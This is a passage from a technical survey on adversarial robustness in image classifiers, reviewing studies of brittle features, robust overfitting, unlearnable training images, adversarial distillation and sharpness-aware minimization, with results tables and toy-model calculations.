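The main problem is that the budget partly determines which features are robust. A larger budget may leave the network fewer robust features to use, whether or not the remaining ones are hard to learn, and clean accuracy can fall for that reason alone. The test attack usually becomes stronger too, which would lower robust accuracy even if the network stayed the same. In single-step training, a larger step also makes the linear approximation less reliable, so a collapse may be due more to the poor attack than to the features.

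Varying $\beta$ at a fixed budget is cleaner because the attacker's strength stays the same, but it changes the easy feature, not the hard ones. To test the difficulty claim more closely, one could adversarially train networks on data like Shah's and vary the number of bands while holding the budget, the margin width and the easy feature fixed.

### Brittle features in medical images

If difficulty drives reliance on brittle features, networks should rely on them more in harder datasets. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues report results for five medical tasks, though they did not design the study to compare difficulty. They used the random-target construction of Ilyas and colleagues to train a WideResNet on brittle features, then measured its balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, on ordinary images.

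The networks trained this way scored well above chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, accuracy was 59.24%, where guessing gives 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, it was 81.62%, where guessing gives 50%. Goh found that random targets can leak some robust information, which applies here too, so these figures may slightly overstate the accuracy possible with brittle features alone.

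Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images corrupted by blur, noise, altered contrast and similar changes. Accuracy from brittle features fell to just above chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST, where it stayed high. On PathMNIST, the accuracy of a normally trained network fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while that of an adversarially trained one fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, the normally trained network's accuracy fell from 82.90% to 27.72% and the adversarially trained one's from 72.60% to 60.90%.

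These figures don't clearly track difficulty. One rough measure of difficulty is the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks, which ranged from 72.60% on OctMNIST to 83.68% on PneumoniaMNIST. PathMNIST had the second-highest accuracy, even though it has nine classes, but discouraging brittle features lowered clean accuracy the most there, by 12.5 points. If networks used brittle features mainly because robust ones were hard to learn, one would expect the largest drop on a harder dataset.

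That is only weak evidence against the claim. The datasets differ in size, number of classes and type of image, and the construction measures how well brittle features can predict labels, not how much an ordinary network relies on them. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 was also inconclusive. The adversarially trained networks became slightly less accurate, while accuracy from brittle features rose a little on some datasets and fell by more on others.

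### Brittle features that mislead

A feature that helps on average can lead a network to misclassify a particular image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for photographs that a network misclassifies because of brittle features, even without an attack. They ran a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Only the standard network was right on 5,002 images (10.00%), and only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140 (4.28%). They call these 2,140 images "jammed".

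A low-pass filter restored the right answer on 31.8% of the jammed images. A stronger filter reduced the standard network's accuracy on the first group from 100% to 23.7%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that fine detail misleads the network on the jammed images and helps it on the first group. But the standard network gets every jammed image wrong by definition, so filtering could not have lowered its accuracy there. It would help to know how many of the images that both networks misclassify are classified correctly after the same filter.

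Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine detail of a jammed image misleads only in combination with the image it came from. When they combined that detail with the broad shapes of an image that both networks classified correctly, the standard network gave the jammed image's wrong label in 0.17% of cases.

Jammed images can occur without a shortage of robust features. Consider the toy task described earlier, with $p = 0.95$. On 4.5% of inputs, the most accurate possible classifier is right and the robust coordinate is wrong. On another 0.3%, the robust coordinate is right, but the brittle coordinates outweigh it and even this classifier gets the answer wrong.

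The jammed images also don't seem to be intrinsically hard. Cropping 2% from the edges and resizing removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the group and added 873 new ones. Two different architectures typically shared less than 15% of the images jammed for either. The images a network gets wrong in this way depend heavily on the network and on small details of framing.

The same comparison shows the problem with using the budget as a measure. As the robust network's $\ell_2$ training budget increased from 0.5 to 1 to 3, the share of images that only the standard ResNet-50 classified correctly rose from 7.61% to 10.00% to 16.93%. The standard network was the same each time, so the rise reflects the robust network's drop in clean accuracy, from 73.2% to 62.8%, and not a growing reliance on brittle features.

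## Robust overfitting and the examples a network cannot learn robustly

Adversarial training with PGD usually avoids the sudden collapse of single-step training, but robust test accuracy can still decline gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, found that a similar network trained without regularisation eventually classified almost all attacked training images correctly.

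Rice and colleagues named this decline robust overfitting and observed it on all four datasets they tried. The table compares the most robust epoch with the end of training, for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet).

| Dataset | Robust test accuracy, best epoch | Robust test accuracy, end | Clean test accuracy, best epoch | Clean test accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
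| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly as robustness fell. The ImageNet figures come from further training of a publicly released network, and they fluctuated a lot between epochs. Picking the best epoch by its test accuracy hardly exaggerates the peak. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to pick the epoch for a smaller network, its robust test accuracy was 0.2 points below the peak. The decline also appears under stronger attacks. Dong and colleagues found that a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 47.74% to 41.84%.

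Limited capacity can't explain the decline, because the same network was more robust 100 epochs earlier. Rice and colleagues found overfitting at every width they tried. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network raised its peak robust accuracy to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy to 51.2%, but that was still a drop of 7 points. Adding 500,000 images with machine-made labels prevented severe overfitting, which fits the data-shortage explanation, but a shortage of data doesn't by itself explain why further training makes a network less robust.

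### Memorising the attacks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, traced robust overfitting to cuts in the learning rate. Robust accuracy stayed roughly level and no overfitting appeared when they never cut the rate, but overfitting began immediately after a cut, whichever epoch they chose for it.

They describe adversarial training as a contest between the attack and the training procedure. At a high learning rate the two reach a balance, and some attacks on the training images keep succeeding. Lowering the learning rate upsets this balance because smaller weight updates let the network fit a more complicated decision boundary around individual images. The network's effective capacity increases because training now uses more of the same architecture's capacity.

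To check this, Wang and colleagues saved the attacked training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested the network on them again from epoch 150 on. If the learning rate had not been cut, the network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. After a cut, it classified most of them correctly but was no more robust on test images.

Their explanation of how memorising these attacks harms robustness on new images is easiest to follow with two classes:

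1. Before the cut, an attack adds a brittle dog pattern to a training photograph of a cat, and the network answers "dog".
2. After the cut, the network learns to answer "cat" for this attacked image, so it now associates the dog pattern with "cat".
3. An attacker who wants the network to mistake a new photograph of a dog for a cat can now just strengthen the dog pattern. Previously the attacker would have had to add a cat pattern, which is harder to introduce into a picture of a dog.

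The false association meets the definition of a robust feature on the training images, because it survives attack there, but not on new images.

Wang and colleagues report four checks of this account. First, they added brittle features to the training images before adversarial training. Stronger features led to a larger loss of test robustness, and the loss was much greater when they cut the learning rate. Second, they found that as overfitting got worse, attacked test images contained less and less of the brittle features of the class the network mistook them for. One would expect this if the attack no longer needed to add those features.

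The third check is the most specific. If the network mistook many training cats for dogs before the learning rate cut, it should mistake more test dogs for cats afterwards. Across pairs of classes, the correlation between these two kinds of mistake grew after the cut and stayed near zero without one. The fourth check follows from the third. Mistakes in the two directions should become more equal in number, and they did. However, cats and dogs resemble each other, and a network that loses robustness for any reason will probably confuse similar classes more often in both directions. The comparison with a network whose learning rate stayed high doesn't rule this out, because that network loses little robustness.

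Larger cuts to the learning rate, up to a factor of 20, led to steadily worse overfitting. Overfitting also got worse as the perturbation budget rose to about 10/255, but eased at larger budgets. A weak attack leaves few brittle features to memorise, and the network presumably can't memorise them under a very strong attack, even with small updates.

In the SVHN experiment of Rice and colleagues, robustness began to fall before any cut in the learning rate. That run started at 0.01, the rate their CIFAR-10 runs reached after the first cut, so the fall probably depends on a low rate and not on the cut itself. Gradual reductions in the learning rate also led to overfitting.

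These memorised features differ from the brittle features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, which do predict the label. In robust overfitting, the network associates a brittle pattern with the wrong class because that happens to fit its training attacks. A shortage of robust features could lead a network to use either kind, but robust overfitting is direct evidence only about memorisation.

### Features shared between classes

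During the same period, a network may also lose robust features that it has already learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* examines features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. The network's score for class $i$ is a weighted sum of the activations $g_1, \dots, g_n$ in its second-to-last layer, so the contributions to that score form a vector

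$$A_i = \left(g_1 W_{i1}, \dots, g_n W_{in}\right)$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects activation $j$ to class $i$. The researchers averaged this vector over attacked test images of each class and computed the cosine similarity between classes. A high similarity means that the same activations support both classes.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, similarity increased between epoch 70 and epoch 108, when the network was most robust, but had fallen substantially by epoch 200. It fell more with larger training budgets, which make overfitting worse in this range.

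The proposed reason is that shared features stop helping once the loss is low. Early in training, wheels help distinguish automobiles and trucks from the other eight classes. Suppose that later in training, the only remaining doubt about an automobile is whether it is a truck, and its automobile score is 1 higher than its truck score. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.31$, however much the wheels add to both scores. To lower the loss further, the network has to give more weight to something that only automobiles have. But when new images are attacked, the wheels would still help rule out animals.

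Heat maps of a few test images illustrate the change. At epoch 108 the automobile score depended on the whole car, including the wheels, but by the end of training it depended mainly on the round roof. The fall in similarity may, however, be a by-product of overfitting. A network that memorises the images of each class separately will also share fewer activations between classes, and the paper acknowledges that memorisation happens at the same time. If shared features do disappear for the proposed reason, the cause isn't a lack of capacity, because the network could represent them at epoch 108.

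### Do networks find the same images hard?

Some training images may cause more of the overfitting than others. Dong and colleagues trained two networks of the same architecture from different random starting weights and ranked all the training images by their loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, so about 92% of image pairs came in the same order in both. Rankings from two different architectures also agreed closely. Difficulty under attack therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of an image, whereas the jammed images described earlier varied much more from network to network.

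Dong and colleagues think that hard images cause overfitting because of their labels. Training labels usually give one class a probability of 100%. That may be too confident for a cat photograph near the boundary with "dog", where an attack within the budget makes the class less clear. The network at first fits such images poorly and later memorises their labels. As evidence for this, they found no overfitting at small budgets, where labels of 100% are more appropriate. Adding a penalty that discourages overconfident predictions also raised the ResNet-18's final AutoAttack accuracy from 41.84% to 49.62%, and almost eliminated the decline from its peak accuracy.

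Dong and colleagues also tested how much a network can memorise by giving every CIFAR-10 image a random label. A WideResNet trained with TRADES fitted almost all the attacked images. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that lowers the loss on unchanged images and separately penalises changes in the output under attack. PGD training failed with the same network and labels until they began with unchanged images and gradually shifted the weight of the loss to attacked ones.

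The network therefore had enough capacity, and it failed because its gradients were unstable. This makes it more plausible that training also contributed to the collapse of Mądry's smallest networks, though a WideResNet is far larger.

### Images that only larger networks learn

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, tested capacity and difficulty together by checking whether small networks fail on particular images that larger ones learn. They trained 60 networks for each of four architectures, using six training methods with ten random starts each. The methods were PGD training, TRADES and four versions of adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match the class probabilities of an already robust teacher network.

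They took each network at its most robust epoch, to limit the effect of later overfitting, and attacked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with ten-step PGD. They called an image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it, and learnable if all 60 classified it correctly. The last two columns of the table count unlearnable images for two of the methods separately. "Chen" is one of the four teachers.

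| Architecture | Learnable, all methods | Unlearnable, all methods | Unlearnable, PGD training | Unlearnable, Chen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 19,385 | 8,979 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 21,899 | 5,217 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 19,610 | 1,697 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 16,397 | 1,559 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

The unlearnable share of the training set falls from 18% for MobileNet-V2 to 3% for the largest network. WideResNet-28-10 networks learned at least 3,520 images that no ResNet-18 learned. On CIFAR-100, the number of unlearnable images falls from 14,727 for MobileNet-V2 to 1,652 for WideResNet-28-10. Lee and Chung conclude that these images contain robust features that smaller architectures can't represent well, and aren't simply corrupted. As the hypothesis predicts, whether an image is too hard to learn depends on the size of the network.

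To see what a ResNet-18 had extracted from attacked training images, they rebuilt the images from its activations. They used much the same method as Ilyas and colleagues, but started from random noise. The learnable images produced recognisable objects, while the unlearnable ones produced noise or distorted shapes, which suggests that the network had found few robust features in the unlearnable images.

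The counts come from training images, so memorisation could explain part of the difference. The network is usually most robust soon after the first cut in the learning rate, when it may already have memorised some of those images.

The Chen column gives some reason to suspect this. Under PGD training, the largest network leaves 81% fewer unlearnable images than the smallest, but among students of the Chen teacher, the reduction is only 19%. This teacher gives uncertain predictions on many of the hard images, so training puts little pressure on its students to memorise them. The comparison isn't decisive, because a large student might be able to learn the robust features of these images and still copy its teacher's uncertainty. But the architecture alone clearly doesn't determine which images are unlearnable.

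In the learnable column, the number of images that all 60 networks classify correctly falls from 21,899 for ResNet-18 to 16,397 for the largest network. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the capacity claim either, since larger networks should agree on more correct answers if they have more robust features. A fairer test would leave the disputed images out of training and then attack them.

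### How unlearnable images harm robustness on other images

Lee and Chung tested whether images that a network can't learn do any harm beyond being misclassified. They trained ResNet-18s on learnable images, replacing between 0% and 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images increased, PGD training overfitted more, and the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened. Students of a confident teacher, "Gowal", also overfitted more. Students of the Chen teacher kept stable robust test accuracy even at 20%, and never fitted all their training images.

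In another test, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and left the others correct. The ResNet-18 still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images, and its robust test accuracy throughout training was almost the same as with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, test accuracy was much lower. The network had evidently learned little from the correct labels of the unlearnable images that helped it classify new images, which supports the view that it had memorised the unlearnable ones.

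Their theoretical model explains how this could damage robustness elsewhere. Each artificial image has one patch with a robust feature, and its other patches contain random noise. Most training images carry a feature $u$ and a few carry a different feature $v$. Both survive the attack, but Lee and Chung fix the student's weights so that it can't respond to $v$. Training then proceeds as follows:

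1. The student learns $u$, and images with this feature soon have almost no influence on the weights.
2. Images with $v$ still have a high loss, because the student can't use the only feature that predicts their label.
3. The student lowers this loss by memorising the noise in at least one of them.
4. An attacker can add the memorised noise pattern to a new image and outweigh $u$.

With a handful of such images in the training set, the attack succeeds on at least about half of new images, even though all of them contain the learnable feature. Without them, the robust error approaches zero. In Li and Li's memorisation proof, the network memorised noise because the attack erased almost all of the signal. In Lee and Chung's proof, the signal survives, and the network memorises because it can't represent part of that signal. However, Lee and Chung assume this limitation, so their proof describes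 the effect of a shortage of robust features without establishing that real networks have such a shortage.

The teacher matters because it can remove the incentive to memorise. Suppose that the student's output is $f$, that a positive output favours the true label, and that the teacher gives this label probability $q$. The slope of the student's loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}} - q$$

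For an image the student has learned nothing about, $f$ is 0 and the first term is 0.5. If the teacher's prediction is equally uncertain, $q$ is also 0.5, so the slope is zero and the image contributes nothing to the weight update. With an ordinary label, $q = 1$ and the slope is −0.5. The confident teacher in Lee and Chung's simulation has an output of at least 10, so the slope is at most −0.49995, practically the same as with an ordinary label.

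This helps explain why a more robust teacher can produce less robust students. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The first had 66.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and was very confident on the unlearnable images. Its students averaged 40.68% robust accuracy, down 7.23 points from their peak. The second had only 57.71% robust accuracy but was much less certain on those images, and its students averaged 50.59%, down 0.53 points from their peak. The two teachers may differ in other ways, though. The second may give softer predictions on all images, and Dong's penalty on overconfidence helped without singling out any images.

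Lee and Chung also identified the test images on which robustness disappears. Between the most robust epoch and the last, ResNet-18s trained with PGD stopped classifying 10.21% of test images correctly under attack and started classifying another 3.30% correctly. The final networks still classified more than 95% of the first group correctly without an attack. Their accuracy on these images fell steeply as the perturbation grew and was close to zero at the full budget, so a smaller perturbation than before was enough to change the answer.

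### Removing easy images and removing hard ones

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, found that removing hard images did not stop robust overfitting, which is evidence against those images being its cause. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and left out images according to their loss under attack. Severe overfitting remained when they removed images with a large loss, starting at about epoch 100, but it disappeared when they removed images with a small loss from the start of training.

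They concluded that as the network gets more robust, the attack starts to have little effect on some images, and further training on those images makes the network worse. To prevent this, they keep the images in training but raise the loss on them, in one version by perturbing the network's weights.

In a follow-up, *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether small-loss images or the attacks on them cause overfitting. They counted an image as having a small loss if its loss under attack was below 1.7. From epoch 100, they trained one network without these images and another that kept the images but did not attack them. Overfitting was much milder in the first network but still severe in the second. Since the networks differed only in whether the unattacked images stayed in the training set, the group inferred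 that the images cause overfitting, not the attacks.

They suggest that the attacks still have an indirect effect. Once a network is very robust on a training image, an attack can raise the loss only by interfering with robust features. What the network then learns from the image generalises less well, so its robustness on new images falls and the gap between training and test robustness widens. To test this, they added extra perturbations to the training images between epochs 50 and 100, before overfitting normally begins. Test robustness fell, and when they gradually made the perturbations larger, the fall resembled robust overfitting.

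The ablations fit poorly with Dong's account and with Lee and Chung's, which both attribute robust overfitting to images that are hard to learn robustly. The second ablation is weaker evidence against Wang's account, in which the network memorises attacks, than it first seems. Training on unattacked images is standard training, which encourages a network to use brittle features, so robust test accuracy could fall for that reason alone, even if removing the attacks had prevented the original kind of overfitting. The ablation also kept the attacks on images with a large loss, which are the most likely to succeed and give the network something to memorise.

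The accounts are easier to reconcile if one follows an image's loss through training. A hard image has a large loss at epoch 100, but its loss becomes small if the network memorises it after the learning rate is cut. Yu and colleagues compared images whose loss was small before the cut with images whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. Many images in that group may be the hard ones that Lee and Chung blame.

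How Yu and colleagues remove images supports this reading. In every batch, they ignore any image whose loss is currently below the threshold. The network can therefore begin to memorise a hard image, but the image is ignored once its loss is low enough. The rule stops the network from thoroughly memorising hard images as well as easy ones, so its success is compatible with either view.

An image with a small loss isn't always easy, either. A loss of 1.7 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-1.7}$, or 18%, for the correct class. With ten classes, a network can misclassify an image at any loss above 0.69, and always does above 2.30. The threshold of 1.7 lies between these values, so the small-loss group may include misclassified images.

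It is harder to explain why removing large-loss images didn't help. One possibility is that too many moderately hard images remained. For ResNet-18, 22,884 of the 50,000 training images were neither learnable nor unlearnable by Lee and Chung's criteria. Their replacement experiment used only the two extreme groups, so it doesn't measure how much the images in between contribute. Yu and colleagues also removed small-loss images from the start of training but large-loss images only from about epoch 100.

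A result from Dong and colleagues also conflicts with that ablation. They used co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each filters out images with suspect labels for the other. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD then fell by only 0.75 points from its peak, compared with 7.72 points in ordinary adversarial training, although the peak was 1.4 points lower. Filtering out suspect images can evidently reduce overfitting under some conditions. One could test whether the two views concern the same images by recording which images' losses fall sharply after the cut, counting how many of them are on Lee and Chung's unlearnable list, and retraining with only those removed.

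## Perturbing the weights during standard training

Adversarial training perturbs the images and lowers clean accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, perturbs the weights instead. Networks trained with SAM are also harder to fool with very small image perturbations. Researchers disagree about whether this is because the networks use more robust features. The answer matters for the hypothesis because SAM changes neither the network architecture nor the data.

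### How SAM works

An ordinary training step computes the gradient of the loss and moves the weights against it. A SAM step computes two gradients:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch of images at the current weights $w$.
2. Take a step of fixed length $\rho$ uphill, to $\tilde{w} = w + \rho\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$.
3. Compute the gradient again at $\tilde{w}$, on the same images.
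4. Go back to $w$ and take an ordinary training step from there, using the second gradient.

The uphill step approximates the weight change of length $\rho$ that raises the loss most, much as FGSM approximates the worst change to an image. Training then favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Near a minimum with curvature $a$, moving one weight by $\rho$ raises the loss by about $a\rho^2/2$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the increase is about 0.5 if the curvature is 100 and 0.005 if it is 1.

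### From stable weights to stable inputs

Zhang, He and colleagues use a single linear layer, $z = Wx$, to explain why stability to weight changes might bring stability to input changes. An attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the input, and SAM adds a matrix $\Delta$ to the weights:

$$W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta \qquad\qquad (W+\Delta)x = Wx + \Delta x$$

Whether the perturbation is to the weights $W$ or the input $x$, the later layers receive $Wx$ plus a small disturbance, which is $\Delta x$ in the first case and $W\delta$ in the second. If training makes these layers robust to $\Delta x$, they may also be robust to $W\delta$.

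The argument can be made exact for a single image. A weight change of length $\rho$ can move $z$ in any direction by up to $\rho \lVert x \rVert$. An input change of length $\varepsilon$ moves $z$ by at most $s\varepsilon$, where $s$ is the most that $W$ stretches any vector. So if no weight change of length $\rho$ alters the network's answer, no input change shorter than $\rho \lVert x \rVert / s$ can alter it either. For example, this bound is 0.2 when $\rho = 0.1$, $\lVert x \rVert = 10$ and $s = 5$.

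SAM doesn't provide this guarantee. It chooses one weight change to raise the average loss over a whole batch, whereas an attacker tailors a change to each image. It takes a single gradient step, which may miss the worst weight change, and it spreads $\rho$ over all the layers. It also doesn't control $s$ directly. In a ReLU network, multiplying $W$ by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction the same, but the same $\rho$ then guarantees robustness only to image changes a tenth as large. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether SAM helps in practice.

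### A gain at very small budgets

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) was the first paper to report the effect named in its title. All three authors later ran more extensive experiments as part of a larger group. The table gives the larger group's results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, under AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255. SGD and Adam are two common rules for turning gradients into weight updates.

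| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Standard, SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 58.3% | 52.4% |

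Zhang and colleagues emphasise the rise in robust accuracy from 3.4% with Adam to 25.4% with SAM. SGD is a fairer baseline, since replacing Adam with SGD already raises robust accuracy by 8 points. The remaining 14-point gain is still large and comes with slightly better clean accuracy. It also grows with $\rho$, as expected if the weight perturbation causes it.

They suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more. SAM does take less computation. It needs two gradients per step, while adversarial training with ten PGD steps took them about ten times as much computation as standard training. But the sixth row makes the suggestion less attractive, because adversarial training with a tiny perturbation budget had 4.4 points lower clean accuracy than SAM at $\rho = 0.4$ and more than twice the robust accuracy.

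The test budget is also very small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image, an $\ell_2$ change of 32/255 moves each value by about 0.6 on the scale of 0 to 255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) includes larger budgets, for ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with 100 PGD steps:

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Standard training | SAM, ρ = 0.3 | Adversarial training |
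|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 61.6% |

The attack aimed for a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake, so these figures somewhat overstate the robustness of all three networks. Even so, SAM's advantage disappeared by 5/255. The advantage lasted longer on SVHN, where SAM raised robust accuracy from 17.5% to 29.4% at 5/255 and from 4.0% to 8.3% at 8/255.

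### The toy task solved for both methods

To support their explanation that SAM puts more weight on robust features, Zhang and colleagues solve the toy task described earlier for all three training methods. As before, $W_R$ is the ratio of the robust weight to the total brittle weight under standard training.

Under adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon < \eta$, the attacker lowers the mean of every brittle coordinate from $\eta$ to $\eta - \varepsilon$ (taking $y = +1$). Otherwise nothing changes, so the solution is the formula for standard training with $\eta - \varepsilon$ in place of $\eta$:

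$$W_R^{AT} = \frac{\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)}{2n(\eta-\varepsilon)}$$

SAM looks for a robust weight $w$ whose accuracy stays high when the weight moves by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The best choice is the point where accuracy is equal at $w - \varepsilon$ and $w + \varepsilon$. Accuracy falls more slowly above its peak than below it, so this point lies slightly above the standard solution. For small $\varepsilon$, Zhang and colleagues obtain

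$$W_R^{SAM} \approx W_R\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon^2\right)$$

The figures in the next table are calculated from the formulas, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for both methods and the earlier values $p = 0.95$, $n = 100$ and $\eta = 0.2$. In the last column, an attacker shifts every brittle coordinate by 0.1 against the label.

| Training | Robust weight ÷ total brittle weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
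|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0736 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| SAM, ε = 0.1 | 0.0741 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 0.1472 | 98.5% | 96.0% |

Adversarial training doubles the ratio, while SAM raises it by 0.7%. But the two values of $\varepsilon$ measure different things. In adversarial training, 0.1 is a change to the input that cancels half of each brittle coordinate's mean, whereas in SAM it is a change to a weight whose value is about 7.4.

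SAM's $\varepsilon$ is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the weights. The proof sets every brittle weight to 1 and perturbs only the robust one, whereas SAM in practice perturbs all the weights. Multiplying every weight by ten wouldn't change any predictions, but it would make the same $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller relative to the weights and its effect on the ratio a hundred times smaller.

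The proof also seems to contain a mistake. A factor that should be $e^{-w^2/2n}$ becomes $e^{-w^2}$, which exaggerates how unevenly accuracy falls on the two sides of the peak. With the correct factor, SAM still raises the ratio, consistent with the theorem, but only by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon^2/3n$, an increase of about 0.003% in this example. To match adversarial training at 0.1, SAM would have to perturb the robust weight by about 18, more than twice the weight's value.

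The toy task can't explain SAM's gain in clean accuracy either. Standard training already gives the best possible clean accuracy on that task, so any extra weight on the robust coordinate must lower it, if only slightly. But on CIFAR-100, SAM raised clean accuracy by about 2 points over SGD. This gain must come from something the toy task leaves out, such as learning from a limited number of images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't apply directly to networks with several layers, though they believe the insight does.

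### What the gain would mean for the hypothesis

If SAM does teach the network more robust features, then limited capacity alone can't have determined how much the network relied on brittle features, because the network, data and task are the same as in standard training.

Adversarial training also supports this conclusion, but less clearly. An adversarially trained network loses clean accuracy, so one could argue that it had to give up brittle features to make room for robust ones. The SAM network improved in both clean accuracy and robustness, which suggests that the standard network could still have become more robust without losing accuracy. Capacity may still matter for the much larger robustness that adversarial training achieves.

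Results for other architectures are mixed. With standard training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 31.7% for PreActResNet-18 and higher, at 39.6%, for the much wider WideResNet-28-10, as the capacity claim predicts. SAM raised the smaller network's robust accuracy to 43.6% and the wider one's only to 42.0%, so changing the training procedure more than made up for the difference in size. SAM improved DeiT, a vision transformer, by 2.9 points.

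The difficulty claim is easier to reconcile with these results, because it allows a better training procedure to help without a larger network.

### Balanced learning of easy and hard features

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM might find features that SGD misses by suppressing features the network has already learned well, which gives the network a chance to learn harder ones. This would counteract the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found.

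They used four datasets in which each image has two labelled features. In Waterbirds, for example, the type of bird and the background usually go together. After training a network, they fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to its last-layer activations, using images in which the two features were unrelated. They used the probe's error to measure how well the network represented each feature, and called the feature with the lower error under SGD the easy one.

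| Dataset | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM represented the hard feature better on every dataset, but "balanced" does not quite describe the results on Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST, where the error fell more for the easy feature than for the hard one.

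To find the mechanism, Springer and colleagues built a task with four coordinates. Two of them form an easy feature that a straight line can separate, and the other two form two interlocking spirals. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. They also simplified SAM so that the uphill step changes only the two last-layer weights, $v_{\text{easy}}$ and $v_{\text{hard}}$. The network learned the spiral feature poorly with SGD, but with SAM it represented that feature better as $\rho$ increased.

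The uphill step has two effects, which a small example illustrates. Let $v_{\text{easy}} = 4$ and $v_{\text{hard}} = 1$, and take a training example for which the easy feature points to the right label with strength 1 and the hard feature to the wrong one with strength 0.5. The margin is $4 - 0.5 = 3.5$, so the slope of the logistic loss is only 0.03, and SGD almost ignores the example. Most of the network's success comes from the easy feature, so the quickest way to raise the loss is to reduce $v_{\text{easy}}$. If the uphill step lowers it to 2 and leaves $v_{\text{hard}}$ alone:

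- The margin drops to 1.5 and the slope rises to 0.18. The example now has six times as much influence on the weights, although the hard feature still gets it wrong.
- The update to the earlier layers weights each feature by its last-layer weight. The hard feature's share relative to the easy one therefore doubles, from 1/4 to 1/2.

Springer and colleagues trained networks with each effect separately. Each effect alone improved the representation of the spiral, and both together matched the simplified SAM. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in the artificial task. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they could confirm only the first effect, because real networks don't represent the two features separately.

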